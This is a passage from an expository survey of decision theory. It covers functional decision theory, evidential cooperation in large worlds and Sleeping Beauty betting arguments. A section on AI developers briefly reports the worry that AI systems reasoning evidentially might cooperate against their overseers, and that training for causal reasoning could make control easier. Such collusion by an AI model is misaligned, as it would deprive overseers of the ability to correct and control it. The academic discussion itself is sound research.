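Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if a conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They also argue that an FDT agent would need to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. But a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can use conditional probabilities, so the example supports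 an evidential treatment of logical facts at least as well as it supports FDT. FDT must also make sense of outputs that the agent knows its function won't give.

A natural solution is to suppose something possible instead. Schwarz suggests "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops a similar idea. In "My algorithm outputs A", "my algorithm" can mean the particular function that the agent in fact computes, and then the supposition may be impossible. If it instead means whichever function the agent computes, the supposition is possible, since the agent might have computed a different one. Most people don't know which algorithm they follow, so the second reading suits them better. Kocurek argues that on this reading FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem.

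An artificial agent with access to its source code may be certain which algorithm it runs, and Kocurek accepts that it may then have to consider counterpossibles after all. The difficulty is therefore worst for the kind of agent MIRI had in mind. The second reading also helps less with a separate copy, because an agent that supposes it runs a different algorithm still has to decide whether the copy does too. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a variant of FDT for much the same reason. An agent that imagines running a different function must also imagine its predictors forecasting as though its actual function had behaved that way, which raises the original question again.

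Kocurek thinks counterpossibles are manageable in any case. One option is to treat a counterpossible supposition as a change in what the agent's symbols mean. The agent's own "not" and "and" may work in unusual ways, but its probabilities still obey the usual axioms when a theorist describes them with the ordinary meanings. This answers Schwarz's worry about incoherence but doesn't settle which reinterpretations an agent should consider. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which assumptions about dependence lead to good results.

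Functional theorists can also point out that their rivals have related problems. In a deterministic world, an act the agent doesn't perform contradicts the past together with the laws of physics, so CDT also has the agent imagine something that could not have happened. An evidential agent can't condition on an act it is certain it won't perform.

Schwarz objects to FDT's verdicts as well. Suppose a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children. This verdict depends on FDT's updatelessness as well as on the shared function. An evidential or functional agent that took its own existence as known would decline. An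 updateless evidential agent might well agree with FDT.

Schwarz would rather make copies cooperate by changing what they want. If each cares about the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating adds 1 to the total whatever the other does, so even causal agents cooperate. A designer could use this method without any theory of logical dependence, but it doesn't settle what agents that remain selfish should do.

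### Comparing like with like

Another objection is that FDT isn't directly comparable with CDT and EDT. Defenders of CDT and EDT usually think of an agent as a particular physical individual, while functional theorists think of it as an algorithm that may run in many places. So when an FDT agent does better against its copy than a CDT agent does against its own, the two cases differ in what counts as the agent as well as in how it weighs its options. The better result doesn't show that agents are algorithms. Someone could just as well identify with their genes and count every carrier of those genes as acting together. They might then do better in dilemmas with their relatives, but that would be a poor reason to believe that people are genes.

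This may partly explain why the rationalist community and academic decision theorists misunderstand each other. The philosopher William MacAskill observes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that many people in the rationalist community take FDT very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the difference to disagreement about what decision theory is for. It also quotes the remark that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT".

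A fairer comparison keeps the algorithm as the agent and changes only the method. "Logical CDT" intervenes on the algorithm's output, as FDT's formula does, while "logical EDT" conditions on it, as in the remedy for the cosmic-ray case. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT in a footnote, but set it aside because they lack a definition of probability conditional on a false logical sentence. An agent with a logical inductor can partly avoid this problem until it works out its own choice.

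MacDermott and colleagues doubt that logical EDT is a separate theory, because evidence about what an agent decides now is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa. Their reasoning seems right as long as the act reliably follows from the calculation. If a cosmic ray or a built-in routine can make the agent act differently from the calculation's output, conditioning on the act and conditioning on the output give different answers.

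Cases where logical EDT and logical CDT differ are harder to find. They would require a logical fact that affects both the agent's decision and something else that the decision shouldn't affect. For instance, a law of physics might influence both the number of planets and which creatures evolve to enjoy chewing gum. But an agent that already knows its own tastes learns nothing more about the planets from deciding to chew gum, so the tickle defence applies.

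Logical EDT and logical CDT do differ in XOR blackmail if the agent updates on receiving the letter. Logical EDT then pays, as ordinary EDT does, while logical CDT refuses because the disaster doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm. Choosing a policy in advance removes the difference. Troll Bridge is harder to resolve because the relevant logical fact is an inconsistency in the agent's own reasoning. An agent might cross safely if it could hold the consistency of its reasoning fixed while it considered crossing, but it would need to know which logical facts to hold fixed.

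MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. In their view, the two theories recommend different choices only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion, and updateless EDT doesn't need a theory of logical causation.

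## Cooperation with distant or unseen agents who reason alike

An agent can cooperate with its copy without knowing where the copy is or being able to reach it. If EDT or FDT is right about cooperating with copies, agents that think alike could in principle cooperate even if no signal will ever pass between them. The most developed version of this idea is *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). Its proponents hold that an agent should give some weight to the values of distant strangers, because doing so is evidence that strangers who reason similarly give weight to its own.

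### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried a many-player prisoner's dilemma on his friends and colleagues. Oesterheld (2017) describes a simplified version in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C or D without talking to the others. A player who answers C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while a player who answers D gets $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D. Whatever the others do, though, a player gets $5 more by answering D, so standard game theory recommends D.

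Hofstadter argued that rational players should still answer C, and he called this reasoning *superrationality*. If the problem has one rational answer and all the players are rational, they will all reach it, just as schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly all get the same result. A player who concludes that C is rational can therefore expect the others to choose it too. Oesterheld prefers to argue from the players' similarity, which doesn't require showing that they are rational. For an evidential player, answering C costs $5 and brings $2 for every extra cooperator it indicates, so the player should answer C if doing so is evidence of more than 2.5 extra cooperators among the other nineteen. That is equivalent to a rise of about 13 percentage points in each one's probability of cooperating.

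If a player tries to do even better by adopting the rule "everyone should cooperate except me", that is evidence that the others will all defect, because they have the same reason to make an exception for themselves.

The argument also fails if the players know too much about each other. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become very good at predicting the answers and tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own answer is then no longer evidence about the others, so an evidential player switches to defecting. The postal worker tells everyone something similar, they all switch, and the prediction comes true. A player who learns that everyone else will cooperate also does better by defecting. A player could avoid this by choosing a policy before meeting the postal worker, as an updateless agent would.

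Oesterheld therefore thinks that superrationality has few uses on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. It matters more between agents that can never observe one another.

### A very large universe

Several theories in physics imply that the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and perhaps infinite. If so, it probably contains a vast number of civilisations that nobody on Earth can affect. Oesterheld expects some of their inhabitants to think about decisions much as some humans do, but to want different things. He also assumes that some of them care about what happens everywhere. A person who wants less suffering, for example, may care about suffering on planets she will never see. Nguyen and Aldred accept in *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* (2024) that ECL matters much less to people who do not care about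 such distant events.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering a bit more, which is worth 1 to agents with its values, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents with other values. Far away, another agent cares about art and has almost run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but she could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two think alike, each one's decision to promote the other's values is evidence that the other does the same.

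An agent may have reason to help strangers who could never help it in return, because its choice is evidence about how other agents who can benefit it will choose.

A causal agent has no such reason to cooperate. It would bind itself in advance to cooperate with future copies of itself, but no commitment it makes can affect distant agents. Oesterheld's argument is meant to work for most non-causal theories, not only EDT, though a functional decision theorist must ask whether such different agents share the relevant computation.

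### What a compromise has to achieve

Suppose agents are split equally between two value systems, and each agent can produce either 1 unit for its own system or 0.7 units for each of the two. If everyone compromises, each system gets 1.4 units for every pair of agents instead of 1.

An evidential agent asks who else is likely to compromise if it does. Let s be the number of extra compromisers that its choice indicates among agents with its own values, counting itself, and let o be the number among agents with the other values. Each of the s agents produces 0.3 less for the agent's values than it otherwise would, and each of the o agents produces 0.7 more. Compromising is therefore worthwhile only if:

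0.7 × o > 0.3 × s

The agent's values gain more than they lose only if o is more than about 43% of s. If s is 1,000,000 and o is 500,000, they gain 350,000 and lose 300,000. If o is only 100,000, they gain 70,000 and still lose 300,000.

The overall strength of the correlations makes no difference here. If every correlation were half as strong, s and o would both halve, and the agent would make the same decision. Strength does matter in a dilemma with a single stranger, where the agent's own sacrifice is a large part of the total. Buhler's *Appendix* on one-off prisoner's dilemmas describes a game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player should cooperate only if the probability that the two decisions are linked is above one third.

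The two sides can also compromise to different degrees. Suppose that everyone's choices match but 90 in every 100 agents share the agent's values. If everyone compromises fully, the majority's values lose 27 and gain only 7. If the majority instead compromises in one case out of ten while the minority still compromises fully, the majority's values lose 2.7 and gain 7, and the minority's lose 3 and gain 6.3. Both sides benefit, but many other terms would also benefit both, and the agents cannot discuss which to choose.

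Oesterheld suggests that all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

This form follows from the modest assumption that the compromise should never rank one prospect below another if every cooperator likes the first at least as much. Oesterheld argues that the weights should be impartial. If each agent gave extra weight to its own values, it would sometimes pass up a chance to benefit others by slightly more than it lost, and if every agent did this, they would all be worse off.

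Deciding which weights are impartial is harder, because a utility function has no natural scale. Someone who likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla might have the utility function 4s + v, where s and v are now the amounts of each cake. The function 400s + 100v describes the same preferences but would count for a hundred times as much in the sum.

### Treutlein's model

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem, although the agents never meet. A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs the agents could achieve together and a *disagreement point*, the payoffs they get if they do not cooperate. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Treutlein shows that the agents can reach such an outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, as Oesterheld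 proposed. But setting the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated.

Treutlein therefore favours the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. For two players with payoffs U₁ and U₂ and disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, the product is:

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

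Multiplying one player's utilities by 100 multiplies every possible product by 100, so it does not change which outcome has the highest product. The solution also follows from a few plausible axioms, so agents that cannot communicate might settle on it independently.

The model allows for uncertainty about who else exists. Each agent has a *type*, which consists of its values and circumstances. Treutlein assumes that the benefits from different agents simply add up, which suits someone who cares about total wellbeing but not someone who cares about the average. If there are n agents, the expected utility of an agent of type t is:

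EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

Here u(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ provides for the values of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability, according to an agent of type t, that any given other agent is of type t′. When n is very large, the first term (what the agent provides for itself) hardly matters. In the example above, compromising is worthwhile if 0.7 × p(other type) exceeds 0.3 × p(own type), so an agent must believe that more than 30% of the others have the other values. The same probabilities can include doubts about whether those agents are similar enough to respond.

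The gains can shrink quickly as this belief falls. Suppose that agents of two types divide their resources between the two value systems, and that the value produced grows with the square root of the resources spent. If each type gives the same probability to any other agent being of the other type, the best symmetrical compromise works out as follows:

| Probability of the other type | Share of resources given to the other values | Gain over not cooperating |
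|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As the other type becomes less likely, each agent gives less and expects fewer agents to give anything in return. Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly if the value of extra resources diminishes faster, as when value grows with the logarithm of resources.

Treutlein uses the *dependency equilibrium*, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to show that an agent could rationally keep to such a compromise. A dependency equilibrium assigns probabilities to all combinations of the players' acts so that every act a player might choose has the highest expected utility conditional on that player choosing it. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player does the best it can while treating the others' acts as fixed, so everyone here would serve only their own values.

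In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, suppose both players are almost certain that they will both cooperate, but think that if one defects, the other almost certainly will too. Each then expects a payoff of about 2 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one if each player expects the other to defect regardless of its own choice.

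Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players and makes none worse off is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium if the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium. This compromise is thus consistent with evidential reasoning, but so are many lopsided ones. The theorem also does not explain why agents would believe their acts are correlated. Treutlein shows that if they regard their acts as independent, every dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Agents that know their own strategies, as in Demski's proof, may regard their acts as independent, and would then have no evidential reason to cooperate.

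The model does not specify what the disagreement point should be when nobody negotiates. One option is for each agent to pursue its own values. Another is for each to choose the threat that would most improve its bargaining position, but this can lead to a compromise that is worse for some agents than a Nash equilibrium.

A group of agents might also do better by leaving the others out. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives an example with three players. If the first two cooperate, each gains $2 and the third loses $2. If all three cooperate, the first two gain $3 each and the third loses $3. The total gain from all three cooperating is $3, so no transfer of money can leave the first two with at least $2 each and the third with no loss. Either the first two would rather exclude the third, or the third would rather nobody cooperated. Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists when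 benefits add up across agents and any group that leaves expects the worst the remaining agents could do while still sensibly pursuing their own values. If the remaining agents would instead go back to a Nash equilibrium, there may be no stable compromise.

### Agents with different options

Distant agents will seldom face the same two options, so it is unclear which of a stranger's acts corresponds to one's own. Finnveden suggests that each agent should think of itself as deciding whether to follow a general procedure for finding a joint plan. The plan must be fair and easy for all participants to settle on, and each must expect it to be better than just pursuing its own values. The reasons for following the procedure do not depend on anyone's particular circumstances, so one agent's decision to follow it may be good evidence that others do the same.

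Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the plan has Bob send $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × 2.33 − 1 and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 2.33, each about $0.17.

More generally, let c(A, B) be the amount by which Alice thinks that following the plan raises the probability that Bob follows it, and c(B, A) the amount by which Bob thinks the reverse. Let l be what each loses by carrying out their own part, and g what each gains if the other carries out theirs. If at least one of them can adjust how much they give, a deal that benefits both exists when:

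c(A, B) × c(B, A) × (g(A) × g(B)) / (l(A) × l(B)) > 1

With a large number of agents like Alice and a large number like Bob, the effect on agents of one's own kind also matters, and the condition becomes:

(c(A, B) × c(B, A)) / (c(A, A) × c(B, B)) × (g(A) × g(B)) / (l(A) × l(B)) > 1

In Finnveden's example, Alice wants paperclips and can make six staples with the resources she needs for one paperclip. Bob wants staples and needs the same resources to make a staple or a paperclip. Each has an influence of 0.1 on the other. If they are the only two agents, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, so no deal is possible. If the universe contains many agents of each kind, with an influence of 0.2 on their own kind, the left-hand side is (0.01 / 0.04) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

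The number of agents on each side cancels out, because the more numerous side can give less per agent. This assumes that both sides agree on the numbers, but an agent that treats its own existence as evidence may conclude that its side is more numerous than the other side thinks. Finnveden also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs about these influences, and is unsure how well the procedure works when everyone is guessing wildly.

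### Are the correlations of the right kind?

One objection is that a human's decision is almost no evidence of what an alien will do. Oesterheld replies that the number of aliens makes up for this. Even if the decision is no evidence about 99.99% of agents, a billion others might each be one percentage point more likely to cooperate, which would mean ten million extra cooperators in expectation.

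Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains many blue balls, so by this comparison the agent is not gambling on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. The comparison works only if the agent's links with different strangers are mostly independent. If there is instead a small chance that it is linked with all of them and a large chance that it is linked with none, it is making that gamble.

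Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what the deciding agent does. Oesterheld expects them to be rare, and points out that the members of a large group cannot, on average, be strongly opposed to one another. For example, if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match.

These replies do not help if an agent's decisions correlate mostly with those of agents who already share its values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which this is plausibly true. DiGiovanni thinks the problem applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences too.

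Buhler makes a related argument in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023 and later published with a warning that it might not reflect the author's current views. Buhler argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Even the same person might reach a different conclusion in another mood. When two agents meet these conditions, Buhler thinks the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. A common origin would also tend to give the agents similar values.

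The fragility of these links reduces s as well as o, so it is not enough to defeat ECL. The argument about common origins is more damaging because it implies a lower o relative to s.

Oesterheld answers that agents with almost any values can use the same decision theory. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, adds that the argument for cooperating is much the same whatever one's values are, so a person's response to it might be as good evidence about people with different values as about people who share them. But Finnveden also sees some force in the objection, because people already know a good deal about how others respond to such arguments. What they learn from their own decision may therefore mostly concern people who are especially similar to them, and shared values may be part of that similarity. Finnveden tentatively estimates that a person's decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence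 about people with different values as about people with the same values.

At 10%, and with equal numbers on each side, the 0.7 compromise fails. An agent should then help others only when they gain more than ten times what it gives up. Oesterheld's suffering reducer, who can provide 100 by giving up 1, should still help. If the figure were below 1%, it would have no reason to. DiGiovanni's objection therefore need not rule out ECL in principle, but it could leave very few opportunities worth taking. Nobody can settle the figure by observing distant agents, and the estimates so far rest largely on intuition.

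### Guessing what strangers want

A cooperator also needs some idea of what the other agents value. Oesterheld thinks the study of biological and cultural evolution provides at least weak evidence of this. Finnveden offers more basic guesses, for example that aliens would prefer more space to less and would rather deal with cooperative agents than aggressive ones.

Buhler doubts that this is enough. The agents whose decisions are linked with a person's may be an unusual subset of those who accept superrationality, so knowing what superrational agents typically want would not reveal what this subset wants. Finding out might require extremely detailed simulations. Someone who guesses wrongly gives up part of what they care about and gets nothing in return, so Buhler recommends acting as if ECL did not exist.

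Proponents can reply that some acts would suit a wide range of values. Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and leaving more specific choices to better-informed descendants. This advice is less likely to go wrong, but many people would support it without ECL.

### What it might mean for AI developers

Much of the practical advice concerns AI, because future systems may know far more about other value systems and may decide how to use resources on a very large scale. Oesterheld suggests that the most important step may be making sure superintelligent systems reason correctly about decision theory.

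Finnveden considers what ECL would mean if developers lost control of a system whose values were very different from those they intended. A system that accepted ECL might treat humans better, provided some distant agents specifically wanted civilisations like ours to survive. It might also avoid conflict with alien civilisations. Finnveden estimates that ECL could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how such systems treat aliens.

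ECL would give humans a reason to benefit distant AI systems only if human choices were evidence about those systems' choices. Finnveden thinks human choices are less likely to be evidence about AI systems' choices than about aliens', because AI systems probably have less human-like minds and face less familiar decisions. A human who follows EDT might suppose that many AI systems follow it too, while few humans do, and conclude that their own choice is stronger evidence about AI systems than about other people. But the AI systems would then expect their choices to be weak evidence about humans, which would give them less reason to help. Even if human choices are evidence about AI systems' choices, Finnveden would be surprised if a random AI system's values deserved more than half the weight of one's own, and does not think ECL makes alignment work much less valuable.

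The Manifund funding proposal *Acausal safety* describes a project by Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen to improve how AI systems reason about decision theory. They worry that developers will push systems towards CDT without noticing, since most multi-agent reinforcement learning leads to CDT-like behaviour. A CDT agent that can shape its successors has an incentive to make them reason similarly, so greater intelligence might not change its decision theory. The team planned to study how training affects models' decision theories, and to produce training data and instructions for developers. They also see a more ordinary use for superrationality, in which a model considers what would happen if every instance of it gave its user the same recommendation.

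Developers may have reason to prefer systems that follow causal decision theory (CDT) because, as MacDermott and colleagues warned, systems that treat their choices as evidence about each other might cooperate against their overseers. According to the project's proposal, developers might train for CDT to make control easier, but could do so only for particular systems. Treutlein notes that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse.

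The project raised about $80,000. Nguyen later reported that the team had focused on measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions with no available ground truth, partly so that the models could help with this research. Thomas Larsen, one of the funders, considered the work promising but thought it might well make no progress, and that progress might not be beneficial. Finnveden would leave most questions about ECL to the future, and suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and humans are more competent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists research on ECL from 2017 onwards, some of it done at the Center, but says that ECL is not currently one of the Center's research priorities.

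## Copied agents and beliefs about which copy one is

A copied agent often cannot tell which copy it is. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways an AI system could face this kind of uncertainty. It might be copied or simulated, or privacy rules might require it to forget what it has seen. For example, a driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a serious mistake may have to judge how good the driver is without keeping any record of earlier mistakes.

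An agent that might be one of several copies needs a *self-locating credence*, a degree of belief about who, where or when it is. Philosophers disagree about how to form one, which complicates the dispute over EDT. An agent's behaviour depends on both its credences and its decision rule, and a mistake in one can cancel a mistake in the other. A bad result therefore doesn't show whether the credences or the decision rule is wrong.

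### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she does not remember the earlier awakening. Every awakening looks the same to her, and she knows the plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

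*Halfers* answer 1/2, arguing that Beauty knew she would wake at least once either way, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because only a third of the awakenings would follow heads if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times.

These answers reflect two general rules. An agent that follows the *self-sampling assumption* reasons as if it had been picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some group, called its "reference class". Under this rule, a world does not become more likely just because it contains more observers, so Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2. An agent that follows the *self-indication assumption* weights each possible world by the number of observers in the agent's position there. Tails gives Beauty two awakenings instead of one, so tails becomes twice as likely as heads.

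Halfers disagree about what Beauty should think if the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. If her reference class contains all her awakenings, the news is evidence for heads, because every awakening after heads is on Monday but only half of those after tails are. *Double halfers* keep their credence in heads at 1/2 because they rule out only the worlds in which nobody has Beauty's exact evidence, which is equivalent to using the smallest possible reference class.

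| | Credence in heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If Beauty's credence in heads is 2/3 once she learns it is Monday, she can be led into a sure loss whichever decision theory she follows. On Sunday she is willing to pay 15 for a ticket that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she is willing to pay 20 for a ticket that pays 30 if it lands heads. If she buys both, she pays 35 and gets back 30 however the coin lands. Double halfers and thirders avoid this loss.

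### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose at each awakening Beauty may take a bet that wins 1 if the coin landed tails and loses x if it landed heads. After tails she bets twice, so always betting has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × x. Before the experiment, she should therefore prefer always betting to never betting whenever x is below 2.

When she wakes, a causal Beauty considers only the bet in front of her. An evidential Beauty takes her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way at any other awakening, so she counts two wins after tails. The largest loss that each would risk is:

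| | Causal Beauty | Evidential Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 1/2 in heads | 1 | 2 |
| Credence 1/3 in heads | 2 | 4 |

Two of the four combinations of decision theory and credence match the best policy. A causal thirder accounts for the extra awakening in her credence, and an evidential halfer accounts for it in her winnings. The other two don't match it, because a causal halfer ignores the extra awakening and an evidential thirder counts it twice.

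Double counting doesn't require memory loss, or even uncertainty about how many copies there are. Suppose that N copies of an agent each consult an instrument about a hypothesis that is as likely to be true as false. If the hypothesis is true, 99% of the copies get the reading "yes", and if it is false, 1% do. Each copy that sees "yes" may take a bet that wins 1 if the hypothesis is true and loses x if it is false. The copies care only about their total winnings, and those with the same reading make the same choice. Judged in advance, betting on "yes" is worthwhile if:

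0.5 × 0.99N × 1 > 0.5 × 0.01N × x

So the best policy accepts any x below 99. Now consider an evidential agent that has seen "yes" and raised its credence in the hypothesis to 0.99. It also expects 0.99N copies to bet with it if the hypothesis is true, and only 0.01N if it is false. It bets if:

0.99 × 0.99N × 1 > 0.01 × 0.01N × x

It therefore accepts the bet for any x below 9,801. The agent counts the reading twice, once in its credence and again in the number of copies that bet with it. If x is 1,000, the agent expects the copies to gain 0.88N in total, but a policy of taking such bets loses about 4.5N on average. A causal agent that updates in the ordinary way considers only its own bet and correctly accepts only if x is below 99.

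A double halfer that follows EDT also stops at 99, even though its credence in the hypothesis stays at 1/2. If N is large, some copies will see "yes" whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the reading rules out neither possibility. Oddly, the agent bets correctly while treating the reading of a highly reliable instrument as no evidence about the hypothesis.

Finding a proof can mislead an evidential agent in the same way. Suppose two mathematical statements each have an independent 50% chance of being true. Half of the copies try to prove one and half try to prove the other, and a copy succeeds whenever its statement is true. A copy that has found a proof assigns a 50% chance to both statements being true. But if both are true, all the copies have proofs, and if only one is true, half do. An evidential agent would therefore risk up to 2 to win 1 in a bet that both are true, although the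 best policy risks no more than 1.

Some defenders of EDT conclude that an evidential agent should calculate expected utilities from its prior probabilities, without updating first. Counting the copies that share its evidence already weights the possibilities as updating would. This argument for updateless choice doesn't rely on thought experiments about blackmailers or coin-tossing predictors.

Another remedy for the instrument case lets the agent keep the update. Suppose the agent's choice is also evidence about what the copies that saw "no" choose, and those copies can bet against the hypothesis on the same terms. Then 99% of the copies win 1 and 1% lose x whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the agent again won't risk more than 99.

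### Which pairings avoid a sure loss

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, argued for the thirder answer with a Dutch book. A bookmaker sells Beauty one ticket on Sunday and another at each awakening:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket (costs 15, pays 30 after tails) | −15 | +15 |
| Ticket at each awakening (costs 10, pays 20 after heads) | +10 | −20 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer considers each ticket fairly priced and would buy them all at a slight discount. An evidential halfer refuses the tickets offered at the awakenings because she expects buying them to gain her 10 after heads but lose her 20 after tails.

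An evidential thirder refuses those bets too, but loses to bets in the opposite direction. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers her an even bet of 25 on heads. At each awakening, he offers a bet that wins 10 after tails and loses 30 after heads, which she values at (2/3) × 20 − (1/3) × 30, or about 3.3. She accepts all the bets and loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. A version published in 2010 includes a proof that both pairings are safe from Dutch books. Let Cr(W) be a halfer's credence in world W, N(W) the number of awakenings there, and X(W) what a single bet gains or loses there. Both kinds of agent accept a bet if:

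Σ Cr(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

The causal thirder gets N(W) from her credence, while the evidential halfer gets it from the number of times she expects to take the bet. The two agents accept the same bets, so if one is safe, the other is too.

The proof holds only if the bookmaker offers the same bet at every awakening and uses no information that Beauty lacks. A bookmaker who offered bets only on Mondays could beat a thirder, but if she knew his plan, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday. Beauty must also have the same information every time she wakes, a condition that Briggs left implicit.

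These results make it hard to use betting to settle what Beauty should believe. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues that she should maximise the growth rate of her wealth, and that this makes her a thirder. At even odds, she would stake a third of her wealth on tails at each awakening. But a halfer who knows that she will bet twice after tails can calculate the same stake. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer answer on the grounds that CDT is unsuited to the problem.

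### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Briggs's implicit condition matters a great deal. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a case in which a Beauty who follows evidential decision theory faces a sure loss whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering the earlier awakening. One fair coin determines whether she wakes in a white or a black room on Monday. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a ticket that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a ticket that costs 24 and pays 33 if the two rooms have opposite colours.

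| | Tuesday's room is grey | The rooms have opposite colours |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | +22 | −20 |
| Tickets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely sequences of rooms contain a white room, and each contains exactly one. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that each has probability 1/3, and that the rooms have opposite colours with probability 2/3. A causal Beauty values the ticket at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential Beauty takes her choice as evidence of what she does in a black room. She expects to gain 18 if the colours are opposite, so she values buying at:

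(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4

So she buys. The situation is the same in a black room, so she buys there too and loses 2 however the coins land. Before the experiment, she would have seen that a policy of buying these tickets loses 3 on average.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. Beauty, who sees white walls, counts what she would win in a black room if the colours were opposite. She leaves out what she would lose in a black room if the other room were grey, because the white walls rule out that sequence. She therefore treats her choice as evidence about agents in another position after her observation has excluded the cases in which they would lose by it. This sort of evidence leads to double counting here, whereas in the instrument example evidence about copies with the other reading prevented it, because both readings appear there whatever the truth is.

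An evidentialist could deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about choices in a black one. Conitzer accepts that this could be right for some agents, for example if a brain scan showed that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain in the two rooms. But a scan could also show that the room's colour has no influence on her decisions. Without any scan, it would be strange for her to think that her choice in one room reveals nothing about her choice in the other. The link doesn't have to be perfect, since the Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99% sure that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

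The argument also works without memory loss. Conitzer replaces the two awakenings with two psychological twins, one for each colour, who share a bank account and cannot communicate. The same bets guarantee that the account loses money. Conitzer is less confident that a guaranteed loss shows irrationality when two people share it, although the twins want exactly the same thing.

Conitzer calls the argument a serious blow to EDT, but it applies only to acts that are evidence about an agent's other choices, not to acts that are evidence about a lesion or a predictor's forecast. An evidentialist could try to restrict EDT to acts of the second kind, though it is unclear whether anyone can coherently separate the two.

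### Deciding without self-locating credences

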